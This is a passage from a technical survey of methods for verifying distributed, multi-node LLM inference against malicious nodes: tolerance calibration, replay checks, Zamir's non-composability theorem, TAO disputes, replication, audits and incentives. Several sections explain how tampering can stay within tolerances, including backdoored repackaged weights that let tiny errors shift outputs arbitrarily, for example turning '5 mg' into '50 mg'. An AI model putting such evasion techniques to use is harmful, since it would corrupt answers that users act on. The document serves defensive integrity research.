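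Across more than 75 attack setups, SENTINEL caught attacks more often when they did more damage to the model. SENTINEL also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that undetected tampering can change the training result only by an amount proportional to the detection threshold. This is useful for training because the model can withstand most of the attacks that go undetected.

SENTINEL's results varied more in larger experiments. With 256 machines, it caught only 26% of those that added noise to their activations, and with a 1.2-billion-parameter model it caught none. When machines running that model sent old activations, it caught all of them, but more than 60% of the machines it flagged, which a user might ban on this evidence, were honest.

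There are strong reasons to doubt that the link between damage and detection carries over to inference. In training, a bad step is one of thousands and the harm shows up in an average over a great deal of text, whereas someone may act on a single answer from inference. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg hardly affects the text's average quality, but it can injure the person who takes the medicine. The experiments also measured attempts to disrupt training, not attempts to change a particular statement while leaving everything else normal.

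SENTINEL also assumes that fewer than half of the machines at each stage are malicious and that honest machines run the first and last layers. But the GLM-5.2 chain has only one machine per stage, and strangers may run nodes 1 and 6. A verifier can collect averages from earlier requests, but honest nodes may produce very different activations for a poem than for a computer program.

Shi and colleagues tried this kind of transfer by splitting three models of 27 to 31 billion parameters into five stages and adapting SENTINEL's averages to inference, with a separate average for each position in the text. They tested it on maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. When every node was honest, the adapted version accepted 98% of the runs on Muse-Glimmer-30B but only 29% on Gemma-4-31B and 12% on Qwen3.8-27B. The thresholds stayed fixed during the test, and more careful tuning might reduce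 these false rejections.

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR accepted all the honest runs on the same three models. The test was easier than real verification, because the researchers used the honest activations as the reference, whereas a real verifier would often have a different graphics card. The result still shows the advantage of comparing a node with a replay of the same request, since the verifier doesn't have to guess what normal activations look like for a poem or a program. Shi and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Cihangiroglu and Nocera, *Integrity of peer-to-peer distributed LLM inference under malicious nodes*, among recent efforts to trace faults in such chains.

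## Setting the tolerance, and what it lets through

The tolerance in a replay check lets honest rounding differences pass. It also lets through any deliberate change small enough to fit within it.

### Why honest machines disagree

Graphics cards usually store activations in BF16, which keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, the numbers it can represent are two apart: 256, 258, 260 and so on. The number 257 falls halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 256. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

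$$(256 + 1) + 1 \to 256 + 1 \to 256$$

$$256 + (1 + 1) \to 256 + 2 \to 258$$

Each number in an activation comes from sums of thousands of terms, which the card splits into parts and adds in parallel. Most cards keep the running totals in 32 bits, which makes the errors much smaller than in this example, but then round the result to BF16 before the next step. The order of the additions depends on which kernel (a small program for one type of calculation) the software picks. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search for the fastest kernel on three types of card. The search chose the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix multiplication sizes. NVIDIA's matrix circuits also round differently from one generation to the next.

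Software can also change the activations. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, compared two versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's computing software, on the same type of card and found that the activations differed by 1% to 5%. Batch size can also change the rounding, though the content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Splitting a model's layers across two or four cards left the results identical, so the pipeline itself adds no error.

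### Calibrating a threshold

The relative distance used in a replay check is the length of the difference between the node's result and the replay's, divided by the length of the replay's result. Length means the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. If the replay gives $(3, 4)$ and the node sent $(3.03, 4.04)$, the difference has length 0.05 and the replay's result has length 5, so the distance is 1%.

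To calibrate a threshold, a developer runs the same inputs through a stage on every type of hardware and software the network allows. They calculate the distance between each pair of results, then set the threshold above nearly all of these distances.

The more checks each answer goes through, the fewer false alarms, or honest results above the threshold, each check can be allowed. Karvonen and colleagues evaluate their methods at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If each of six stages had that rate and the errors were independent, $1 - 0.99^6$, or 5.9%, of honest answers would lead to an accusation. Keeping false alarms to 1% of answers requires a rate of about 0.17% per stage. That is about one honest run in 600, so the developer needs thousands of honest runs to estimate the rate well.

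In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) set a separate tolerance for each operation in the model, such as one matrix multiplication. They ran 50 inputs per model on four types of card and recorded the distribution of differences between the cards' results. For each operation, they took the largest values from any pair of cards and multiplied them by three as a safety margin. They then tested 1,000 honest inputs, and none raised a dispute, even without the margin.

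### Too tight or too loose

The threshold must be loose enough that the verifier doesn't flag honest nodes, but if it is too loose, the verifier accepts altered results. It must also allow for the largest difference between the results of any two honest machines in the network. If some nodes run the older CUDA version in Cankaya's comparison and others run the newer one, the threshold has to be above 5% for every node, including those whose results would match the verifier's exactly.

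Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model like GLM-5.2. Even when run honestly, one widely used inference program produced differences as large as those caused by storing the KV cache at 8-bit precision. They left the program out of the honest group because a tolerance wide enough to include it would also have accepted the lower precision.

Even then, mixing two types of card made small deviations hard to detect in the tokens. One such deviation was a simulated bug that picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. A verifier using the same hardware and software as the provider could detect this bug from a few thousand tokens.

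Tolerances chosen by hand are often much looser than they need to be. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) replaced hand-picked tolerances in tests of GPU programs with measured ones, which were typically about 200 times tighter. The share of bugs detected rose from 73% to 82%, while false alarms rose from zero to 1.1%. The bugs were programming errors, not attacks, but the result suggests that a network with hand-picked tolerances could tighten them considerably without accusing many honest nodes.

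### Why a small error can matter

Random rounding errors mostly cancel. Suppose a card adds 6,144 terms and each addition introduces an error of at most $u$. The total error is typically no more than about $\sqrt{6{,}144}\,u$, or $78u$, if the signs are random, but it can reach about $6{,}144u$ if every error has the same sign. Someone who chooses the errors can make them add up, so a deliberate change can affect the answer far more than rounding errors of the same size.

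How much error it takes to change an answer depends on how close the leading tokens' scores are. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) shows that if no token's score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the leading token stays in front as long as its lead is greater than $2\varepsilon$. At worst, its score falls by $\varepsilon$ and the runner-up's rises by $\varepsilon$. On a small Qwen model, the largest error Karim measured was 0.21, so any token at least 1.53 times as likely as its nearest rival was safe. At 3 of 512 positions, the scores were close enough that the choice changed.

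Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly a text diverges after one changed token. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches that varied with the load. The two outputs for a request often matched for the first few hundred tokens, but after the first difference, most of the plotted pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens. So if a model is nearly undecided between "5 mg" and "50 mg", a tiny error can change the dose and the text that follows it.

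A user therefore wants a guarantee that the final scores are within some $\varepsilon$ of the correct ones. Checking that every layer is correct within a small tolerance seems like a natural way to get it.

### Zamir's theorem

In February 2026, the computer scientist Or Zamir proved that such checks do not guarantee this. The proof, in Zamir's *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (2026), concerns a simple kind of network with $k$ layers:

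$$y_0 = x, \qquad y_i = \text{ReLU}(A_i y_{i-1}) \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k-1, \qquad y_k = A_k y_{k-1}.$$

Here $x$ is the input, each $A_i$ is a table of weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The machine being checked reports a result $\hat{y}_i$ for every layer. The verifier checks that $\hat{y}_0 = x$ and that every number in $\hat{y}_i$ is within $\delta$ of what layer $i$ should produce from the reported $\hat{y}_{i-1}$. This corresponds to replaying each stage on its actual input.

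Take any such network $F$ whose outputs lie between $-R$ and $R$ and whose weights are no larger than $g$ in size, where $g > 1$. The theorem says that for any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is another network $F'$ with the same number of layers and two properties:

- Computed exactly, $F'$ gives the same output as $F$ for every input.
- For every input and every target output between $-R$ and $R$, some set of reported results passes all the layer checks and ends in exactly that target.

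To build $F'$, Zamir adds two numbers, $t^+$ and $t^-$, to each hidden layer for every output. The first layer sets them to zero, the next $k-2$ layers multiply them by $g$, and the last layer adds $M(t^+ - t^-)$ to the output, where

$$M = \frac{2R}{\delta g^{k-2}}.$$

In an exact computation, the extra numbers stay at zero and change nothing. Now suppose the machine reports $t^+ = u$ after the first layer, where $u$ is at most $\delta$. This passes the check. The machine then computes every later layer correctly, so those checks find no error at all. By the end, the output has moved by

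$$M g^{k-2} u = \frac{2R}{\delta}\,u.$$

Since $u$ can take any value from 0 to $\delta$, the output can move up by any amount from 0 to $2R$. Using $t^-$ moves it down in the same way. Any two outputs in the range differ by at most $2R$, so these shifts can move the output from any value in the range to any other, which completes the proof.

The numbers involved can look ordinary. Zamir's example has outputs up to 20, a tolerance of 0.001, a factor of 2 per layer and 20 layers. The final weight is then

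$$M = \frac{2 \times 20}{0.001 \times 2^{18}} \approx 0.15,$$

which would not stand out in a normal model. With these values, an initial error of 0.00025, a quarter of the tolerance, moves the output by 10.

The checks guarantee the final output only if $\delta = 0$, because exactly one set of results can then pass. If $\delta$ were 10,000 times smaller but not zero, the same 20 layers would need a final weight of about 1,500, which would be conspicuous, but 14 more layers would bring it back below 0.15.

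The theorem applies to a specially built equivalent of a network and does not show that every ordinary model has this weakness. The proof also leaves out attention and the rescaling steps in a language model. In a pipeline, one dishonest node could not add the extra numbers to the other nodes' layers. The danger is greater if the attacker also supplied the weights, perhaps as a convenient repackaged copy of a popular model. Zamir points out that such a copy would pass any test of its behaviour, because it behaves exactly like the original until someone exploits it.

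Shi and colleagues found in November 2026 that deviations about as large as those caused by hardware differences between honest nodes could disable answers in practice. They also found that existing checks often missed these deviations or failed to identify the node responsible.

### Using one class of hardware

The simplest remedy is to make honest machines agree exactly. Cankaya found that repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different GPUs of the same type, when the weights, software versions, division of work and batch size (the number of requests processed together) were also the same. This required recording the batch size at each step, but no slower settings. Certain kernels for compressed integer weights did not match because they add partial results in whatever order those results finish, so anyone running a compressed model should test for this first.

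A network that accepts only one type of GPU, such as the RTX 4090, is less open because it turns away everyone with a different card. It could instead group its nodes by GPU type and have each group check its own members, but then each group needs enough honest verifiers. *BlockLock* (2026), another system for reproducible inference, also treats each GPU architecture as a separate deployment and claims identical results only within each one.

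Identical hardware also doesn't guarantee a match in the single-pass replay. Cankaya found that prefill and decoding round differently, so the replay may not match an honest node that generated the answer token by token. *Vosti* (2026) is an inference system designed to remove this and other differences. It passed all 5,488 bit-for-bit comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models, including those between prefill and decoding.

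A verifier may not need the same card. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA data-centre card. It reproduced every bit of the tested layers of a 4-billion-parameter model. It does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-5.2, and it is so slow that Cankaya proposes using it only on random samples.

### Deterministic kernels

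Developers can also use kernels that always add numbers in the same order, however many requests the card is processing. Gond and colleagues measured the slowdown in SGLang, a popular inference program. Throughput fell by 24% to 36% when every request used these kernels. In another test, only one of the 11 requests the server was handling needed a reproducible answer, but all of them had to use the slower kernels, and total throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

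LLM-42 avoids most of this loss by generating tokens with the normal fast kernels and checking them afterwards. It replays the new tokens in fixed-size blocks, so the card always adds in the same order. If a token differs, LLM-42 keeps the tokens before it, takes the replay's token at that position and continues from there. It also replaces the KV cache entries with those from the replay, so small differences don't carry over. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second.

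In a pipeline, each block would need another trip through the chain. With blocks of 64 tokens, a 500-token answer would need about eight extra trips, which seems acceptable. However, Cooper and colleagues note that LLM-42 gives reproducible results only within one GPU architecture. It also doesn't detect a dishonest node by itself, since the machine that generates the tokens also replays them. But because the results are reproducible, an outside verifier with the same setup can require an exact match.

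Cooper and colleagues' fixed-order kernels suit networks with mixed hardware better. Their 32-bit matrix multiplications matched exactly across three generations of NVIDIA cards and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than an earlier 32-bit method. The kernels don't cover attention or the rescaling steps, so complete activations may still differ slightly.

Computing in 32 bits helps even if the order varies. With the earlier method, the three cards' results differed by at most about five millionths of the output's scale, roughly 10,000 times less than BF16 rounding. A network that can handle the extra computation could use a far tighter tolerance.

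### Checking the pattern of errors

An error of a given overall size can be spread across an activation or concentrated in a few numbers. Suppose the 6,144 numbers in an activation are all about equally large. Changing every one by 1% gives a relative distance of 1%, but so does changing a single number by 78%. A check that uses only the total distance gives the same result for both.

*VeriLLM* also averages the differences with their signs. Honest rounding should go up about as often as down, so the average should be close to zero. The average was 0.002 between an Apple M4 and an RTX 5090. When the RTX 5090 ran a compressed model, the average was 0.014, outside the permitted range of −0.01 to 0.01. This test needs plenty of data, because with only 64 numbers the honest average was 0.009.

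Yao and colleagues' thresholds limit the whole distribution of errors, so they catch a few large errors even when most are tiny. They tried to change a model's prediction while keeping every operation within its limits, but every attempt failed, even with the thresholds set to three times their measured values. When they instead used theoretical limits on random rounding error, up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded.

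This is encouraging evidence for detailed checking, but the models ran in 32-bit precision, where differences between honest machines are tiny. The method also requires a verifier to compare individual operations inside a stage, and a committee with an honest majority to settle close cases. A pipeline that records only BF16 activations at stage boundaries gives a verifier much less information.

### Exact integer arithmetic

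Whole numbers avoid the rounding problem because 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in any order, provided the total fits in the available bits. Karim's program, tritify, converts a model's weights to integers and runs every step in integer arithmetic, with fixed rules for rounding. It split a small model across six machines, including two Raspberry Pis, and produced exactly the same output as a single machine. It also ran GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, on three machines, and the results matched a single-machine run at all 46 layers.

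Running a model with integer weights is slow and takes a lot of memory. GLM-4.5-Air took about ten and a half minutes, including setup, to answer "The capital of France is Paris". Its integer weights filled 427 GB, or four bytes per parameter. At four bytes per parameter, GLM-5.2 would need about 3 TB, or roughly 500 GB on each of six nodes.

The integer model also only approximates the original. In the first 16 layers of GLM-4.5-Air, it chose the same small networks as the original in 448 of 480 cases. The verifier must also follow the same schedule of prefill and decoding, because tritify scales its integers to the largest value in each batch of work. Karim shows that honest machines agree exactly, but leaves a full protocol for catching dishonest ones to future work.

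*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) combines integer inference with cryptographic proofs of randomly chosen parts of the computation. One inference with Llama-2-70B took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent on the integer computation. Verification took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor and did not need the model's weights. But the proof covered only 5 of 163 parts, so tampering confined to one part would have had about a 3% chance of being detected.

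## Establishing which node was at fault

A failed check is enough reason to discard an answer, but the coordinator has to know which of the six nodes caused the deviation before it withholds a node's pay or bans it. This can be hard to work out, because a deviation often becomes visible some way after the point where it began.

*SENTINEL* describes how later layers in pipeline training can amplify a corruption from an early stage. The corruption may cross the detection threshold only several stages later, and the verifier then flags an honest machine. Deviations can also shrink. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20B by amounts about as small as rounding errors, in 32-bit precision. Some changes died out in the early layers, while others grew more than a millionfold. The experiment does not show how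 a much larger change, such as a deliberate shift of 1%, would grow. Still, the size of a deviation at one boundary seems to be a poor guide to where it started.

### Two ways to compare

Suppose the tolerance is 1%, node 2 sends activations that are 0.6% off, and each later stage makes the deviation a fifth larger. The other nodes are honest. A verifier could compare each node's output with a clean run, in which a trusted machine runs all 78 layers on the same tokens. Or it could replay each stage on the input that the node actually received. Leaving out rounding, the distances would be:

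| Node | From a clean run | From a replay on the received input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 0.72% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.86% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.04% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.24% | 0% |

In the clean-run comparison, node 5 is the first to exceed 1%, so its honest operator gets the blame. The replay clears node 5, which processed a bad input correctly. But it also clears node 2, because a 0.6% deviation is within the tolerance. If node 2 had been 1.5% off, the replay would have flagged only node 2.

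The replay is the better basis for a penalty because an honest node passes it whatever the earlier nodes did, but it requires someone to keep the activations from every boundary. The clean run is still worth doing for important answers because it can reveal a small deviation that has grown. If the clean run fails and all six replays pass, the client should discard the answer without punishing anyone.

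Once *SENTINEL* flags a machine, it instead labels later anomalies in the same batch as "tainted by upstream". That protects honest machines only if the verifier catches the deviation at its source, so in the example it would still blame node 5. *SENTINEL* also counts each machine's violations and subtracts one after 100 clean steps in a row. It bans a machine after five violations, or immediately for a deviation 100 times over the threshold. This spares honest machines that occasionally produce a bad result, but in inference it would also spare a node that tampers with one request in a thousand.

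### Signed records

A replay on the received input is fair only if the record of that input is right. Node 3 might say that it sent something else, or node 4 might change its copy afterwards. Signatures can settle this, provided each node has its own signing key:

1. Node 3 computes a hash of the exact bytes of $h_3$. It signs the hash together with the request number, the stage and the token positions.
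2. Node 4 hashes what it received. If the hashes match, it signs the same statement as a receipt. If they don't, it asks for the data again.
3. Node 4 runs its layers and signs a hash of $h_4$, and so on down the chain.
4. The coordinator keeps the signatures, and the coordinator or the nodes keep the activations.

Most disputes then have a clear answer:

| Dispute | What the signatures show |
|---|---|
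| Node 3 denies sending the recorded $h_3$ | Node 3 signed the hash of those activations |
| Node 4 denies receiving them | Node 4 signed a receipt for the same hash |
| Node 3 signed two different hashes for one transfer | The two signatures together prove it |
| Node 4 gave no receipt | Nothing, since the message may have been lost |

In *VeriLLM*, the scheduler also signs everything it forwards, so a node doesn't take the blame for a change made on the way.

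If neighbouring nodes 3 and 4 collude, they can sign any $h_3$ they like. But node 3's output must still follow from $h_2$, and node 4's from the signed $h_3$. If their change is larger than the tolerance, at least one of them fails its replay, though they can choose which.

The verifier still has to run the replay, because a signed hash doesn't show that the node did its work correctly. It has to use the signed hash to confirm that the stored activations are genuine, and then compare those activations with the replay. It can't compare the signed hash with a hash of the replay's result, because one rounding difference changes the whole hash.

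All signatures must be in place before anyone knows which stages the verifier will check. *Seal, Then Sample* shows that a cheat who can work out the selection from the commitments alone can invent a false boundary, see which parts the selection would cover, and try other versions until it misses the false part. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The defence is to accept only one record per request, then draw the selection using a random number that the nodes could not predict. The network also needs a rule for nodes that refuse to hand over their data after learning that the verifier has picked them.

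### Searching by halving

A verifier may not want to examine every stage of a long pipeline. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older idea for settling disputes between two computers. If both start from the same state and finish with different results, there must be some step where they had the same state before it and different states after it, and a referee only has to recompute that step.

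Suppose node 2 tampered, and the verifier has a clean run that should match an honest chain to the last bit. The two agree on the input and differ at $h_6$. The search goes as follows:

1. Compare $h_3$. It differs, so the fault is in stages 1 to 3.
2. Compare $h_1$. It matches, so the fault is in stage 2 or 3.
3. Compare $h_2$. It differs, so node 2 is at fault.

The search always ends at a node that received the right input and sent the wrong output, provided that both runs start from the same tokens, honest machines agree exactly, and at least one run is honest. If several nodes tampered, that node may not be the first of them.

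If the search accepts values within a tolerance instead of requiring an exact match, it can accuse an honest node. In the table above, $h_3$ is 0.72% off and counts as a match, which sends the search to stages 4 to 6. There, $h_4$ also counts as a match but $h_5$ does not, so the search wrongly accuses node 5.

Arun and colleagues get exact agreement by fixing the order of additions. On data-centre cards, this made inference 58% slower for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 98% slower for one with 8 billion. Their software works in 32-bit precision on a single card, and they leave support for models split across several machines to future work.

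They don't use halving themselves, because sending all the hashes at once is quicker with fewer than 100 checkpoints. The same applies to a six-node chain, where a verifier might as well compare every boundary or replay all six stages in parallel. Halving is more useful inside a stage, which may contain hundreds of separate operations.

### TAO: disputes over a single operation

TAO (Yao et al., EuroSys 2026) narrows a dispute to one operation without requiring results to match exactly. A proposer runs the whole model, posts a hash of the result and stakes a deposit. The result stands unless a challenger reruns the model within a set period, gets a result that differs by more than the tolerance, and objects.

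The proposer then divides the model's operations into slices and commits to the input and output of each. The challenger reruns the slices and names the first one whose output is outside the tolerance, which means accepting all the earlier slices and therefore the input to the named one. The two repeat this process within the named slice until a single operation is left. Both sides have accepted that operation's input, so they only need to judge the operation's own error, as in a replay on the received input.

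TAO has two limits for that error. One comes from a formula for the worst possible rounding. For a sum of $n$ numbers, with $k = n - 1$ additions,

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \frac{ku}{1 - ku} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|,$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the computed sum, $s$ is the exact one, and $u = 2^{-24}$ in 32-bit precision. For 4,096 numbers, the limit is about 0.024% of their combined size. For independent errors, Yao and colleagues also derive a limit of roughly $4u\sqrt{k}$, which holds with a probability of at least 99.93% and is 16 times tighter in this example.

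If the proposer's result exceeds the theoretical limit, the proposer loses the deposit. Otherwise the committee reruns the operation and votes using the measured tolerances, which for language models are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical limits.

The committee is another party to trust, but the tests show why TAO needs it. Under the worst-case formula, up to 12.6% of attempts to change Qwen3-8B's next token succeeded. Under the measured tolerances, even when tripled, attempts closed on average only about a tenth of the gap between the original token and the target.

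Yao and colleagues measured the cost of a dispute on four models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations each:

| Cost | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Rounds, with two slices per round | 11 to 13 |
| Challenger's computation during the dispute | 0.39 to 1.24 runs of the model |
| Fees on an Ethereum test network | About 2 million gas, Ethereum's unit for charging for computation |
| Slowdown when nobody objects (Qwen3-8B) | 0.3% |

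Using 12 slices per round instead of two cut the number of rounds from about 11 to about three on a smaller model. The 0.3% figure understates the work of verification a little, because someone still has to rerun the model to notice that anything is wrong.

TAO could also identify the node at fault in a pipeline. Each operation belongs to one layer, and signed records would show which node ran that layer. But Yao and colleagues designed TAO for a proposer that runs the whole model, so each pipeline node would have to commit to its own intermediate results. Their test on Qwen3-8B covered only the next token. For longer answers, they suggest finding the first disputed token and then searching within that step, with a fixed rule for choosing between nearly tied tokens.

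Small permitted errors could grow inside a slice until its output fails, even if every operation in it passes. The challenger would then lose the dispute despite being right about the output. This is unlikely in the 32-bit tests, where differences between cards were typically a few millionths and did not build up with depth. A chain that uses BF16 would leave much more room for errors to grow this way.

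### What SYNTHETIC-2 did

SYNTHETIC-2, the data-generation run from mid-2025, had to identify faulty nodes among machines run by strangers. It used TOPLOC v2, a pipeline version of the fingerprints that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues introduced in *TOPLOC* (2025). Under the rules that Prime Intellect announced, a correct final output counts as evidence that every node computed its stage honestly, and the whole group earns its reward. If the output fails, the project rejects it, and the verifier replays the stages one by one to find the first faulty node, which loses its reward. A separate check, similar to Token-DiFR, covers token sampling.

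This saves a lot of work when nearly all outputs pass. It should also catch a node that uses weights that need less compute or skips several layers, because the damage affects the whole answer. However, partial corruption is a counterexample to the stronger claim in Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) that success at the final stage "implies the integrity of all stages".

Suppose node 2 shifts the activations at one token so that the model writes "50 mg" instead of "5 mg". If the final check replays only the last stage on the input it received, the last node passes because it computed its stage correctly, so the check has to use a clean run of the whole model. Even then, TOPLOC's fingerprint keeps an average of only four values per token, and the change may disturb too few of them to fail the check. The later tokens still match, as they do with LOGIC.

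A deviation can also shrink below the tolerance before the last stage. This often doesn't harm the user, although a node that skipped some work still gets paid. But even a deviation this small can matter when two tokens are nearly tied. When Islam and colleagues set up such a tie and changed the input by no more than a hundred-millionth, the leading token switched between neighbouring test points about 16% of the time.

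Whether the rule blames the right node depends on the input to each replay, which Prime Intellect does not specify. If a node's replay uses the activations that the node received, the rule works as intended. If it uses activations from a clean run, node 5 in the six-node example would lose its reward because node 2 tampered.

The run used 1,253 graphics cards and produced four million samples, and checking a sample typically took a twenty-fifth of the work of generating it. Prime Intellect reports 37 penalties as a false-positive rate of 0.000925%, or one in about 108,000 samples. Each operator's risk of a wrongful penalty was higher than that, because each produced many samples. If all 37 penalties were false positives, the check caught no dishonest nodes. The run can't show how much tampering the check would miss, because there may have been no dishonest nodes to catch. To measure that,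 the project would have to plant altered samples and count how many the check catches.

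## Choosing protection for a given use

Protection against dishonest nodes requires more computation, adds delay or makes the network less open, and no single method works against every attacker. Audits can deter an operator who cheats to save electricity, but they may not deter someone who wants to change one dose in a medical answer. Running a stage on more machines makes the answer more reliable but lets more strangers read the prompt. The right choice depends on what the user will do with the answer, how long they can wait, and whether they have a trustworthy machine that can repeat the work.

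### Running each stage more than once

In replication, several nodes run the same stage on the same input, and the system keeps the result that most of them agree on. Suppose 5% of nodes are malicious, and three independently chosen nodes run each stage. Attackers can win the vote only if at least two of the three are malicious, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725.$$

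Across six stages, the chance that attackers control the vote in at least one stage is $1 - 0.99275^6$, or about 4%, compared with 26% when one node runs each stage. Running more copies of each stage lowers the risk further but exposes the prompt to more machines.

| Copies of each stage | Computation | Chance that attackers control a stage | Chance that a malicious node sees the request |
|---|---|---|---|
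| 1 | 1× | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 3× | 4% | 60% |
| 5 | 5× | 0.7% | 79% |

The system should vote after every stage. Running three complete chains and voting on their answers would take the same amount of computation, but two or more chains would include a malicious node 17% of the time. Long answers from honest chains also differ too often for a simple vote to work.

The system can get the same 4% with less computation by running two copies of each stage and adding a third only when the first two disagree. Attackers still need two malicious nodes out of three to get a false result accepted. Even if every malicious node always tampers, the first two copies disagree at about one stage in ten, so the total computation is about 2.1 times that of a single chain. However, the request has to wait whenever a stage needs a third copy.

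Voting also requires comparable results, but honest nodes with different graphics cards round differently. A system that always runs three copies can take the median of the three values for each number in the activation. If only one node is malicious, the median always falls within the range of the two honest values, so the attacker can shift it by no more than the rounding difference between them. This increases traffic because each node must send its activations to three machines. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, sending 50 MB of activations for a prompt would take 12 seconds per hop instead of four.

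These figures hold only if the nodes are independent. Volunteer computing projects, which send scientific calculations to people's home computers, typically compare two or three results for each piece of work. In *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms*, Silaghi and colleagues point out that simple majority voting doesn't protect against volunteers who collude. Their method for finding colluders worked well in simulations where most nodes were honest. Voting also gets much weaker as the share of malicious nodes rises. At 20%, attackers would control at least one stage in 48% of six-stage chains, even with three copies of each stage.

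### Auditing a random share of requests

An audit replays a randomly chosen request after the user has received the answer. If the network audits a share $p$ of requests and each audit recognises tampering with probability $d$, a node that alters $n$ requests is caught with probability

$$1 - (1 - pd)^n.$$

If audits cover 1% of requests and detect 90% of the alterations in them, a node that alters one request has a 0.9% chance of being caught. The chance reaches 50% after 77 altered requests and about 99% after 500. A replay takes between 1% and 70% of the original computation, depending on the workload, so auditing one request in a hundred adds less than 1% to the total computation.

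This idea also comes from volunteer computing. *Sabotage-tolerance mechanisms for volunteer computing systems* (Sarmenta, 2002) introduced it as spot-checking. According to the 2001 conference version, voting reduces errors exponentially as copies are added, but requires every piece of work to be done at least twice. Spot-checking reduces errors only in proportion to the amount of work, but requires much less extra computation. Spot-checking therefore suits a long scientific project, where a saboteur has to return many bad results to do much damage.

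It is much less suitable for a user with one important question. At these rates, a single altered dose goes undetected 99.1% of the time, and even a successful audit may come after the patient has taken the medicine. Such a user should have the answer replayed before acting on it, which raises the chance of catching the alteration to 90%, if the check is that good at detecting small changes.

### Making cheating unprofitable

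Lin and Zhang's scheme, the Open Inference Market, combines audits with held-back pay. The held-back pay serves as collateral, so someone with one graphics card and almost no savings can join.

The network publishes a random number only after it has logged a signed receipt for each finished job. The receipt and the number together determine whether the job is audited, so a worker can't know in advance which jobs will be checked. Anyone can repeat the selection, so the market operator can't secretly exempt a favored worker.

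Suppose a worker earns $r$ per job, does $\lambda$ jobs a day and waits $W$ days for payment. The pay on hold settles at $E = r\lambda W$. Cheating on a job is unprofitable on average if

$$p\,d\,E \ge g,$$

where $g$ is the gain from cheating. For someone who only wants to save electricity, $g$ is at most $r$. Using that maximum, the minimum number of audits per worker per day is

$$p\lambda = \frac{1}{dW}.$$

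The number of replays needed per worker per day doesn't depend on how many jobs the worker does, because a busier worker also has more pay to lose. With 90% detection, a seven-day wait and a safety factor of two, about 0.32 replays per worker per day are enough. For a worker who does 2,000 jobs a day, that is one job in 6,300. This worker has the pay for 14,000 jobs on hold, so each act of cheating costs them two jobs' pay on average and gains them at most one.

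The market audits new workers more heavily, starting with their first job, which it always checks. New workers also put down a deposit of about a ninth of one job's pay. The audit rate then falls as their held pay builds up. At 2,000 jobs a day, a new worker needs about 21 replays before the held pay reaches the full amount.

Audits can also punish honest workers. Let $f$ be the probability that an audit wrongly accuses an honest worker, and $\varepsilon$ the largest share of income that such a worker will accept losing this way. Their average loss per job is $pfE$, which must not exceed $\varepsilon r$. Combining this with the condition for deterrence gives

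$$\frac{f}{d} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{g}{r}.$$

The audit rate and the amount on hold cancel out, so neither a longer wait nor a bigger network can make up for a check that accuses too many honest workers. If workers accept losing 1% of their income, $\gamma$ is 1 and detection is 90%, the false-accusation rate can be at most 0.9%. Karvonen and colleagues' usual setting of 1% would narrowly fail, though an appeal or a second check could lower the rate. The running averages that Shi and colleagues tested would fall far short.

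This scheme is harder to apply to a pipeline because each worker in the market runs a whole job on a single card. In a six-node chain, the audit also has to find the node at fault, and blaming the wrong one counts as a false accusation. Someone must keep the boundary activations until the random number is used to choose which requests to audit. These activations take up 340 MB for a request with a long prompt, so a chain that serves 2,000 such requests a day would need 680 GB of storage if the choice takes a day, or 28 GB if it takes an hour.

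The penalty is also far too small to stop a saboteur. At BeeNet's rates, a worker who produces 500 tokens per job and does 2,000 jobs a day earns about six cents a day, so only 39 cents are on hold after a week. Even if the network audited every job and caught every alteration, an attacker who expected to gain ten dollars from one answer would accept that loss. In theory, a deposit could deter a theft worth $1,000, but it would have to be about $111,000 if the network audited 1% of requests and detected 90% of the alterations in them.

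Auditing one job in 6,300 is enough to make it unprofitable for a node to skip computation to save electricity, but it would catch a node that altered 500 requests only about 7% of the time. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that their model counts only saved computation as a gain from cheating. They mention workers who resell prompts as an exception, and initially give outside workers only jobs whose owners have agreed to let strangers read them.

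### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can protect the answer even if every node is malicious. Whoever ran the model attaches a proof that the answer follows from a given prompt and set of weights. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the model, and a false answer has a negligible chance of passing. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that this guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions, whereas protected hardware requires trusting a chip maker.

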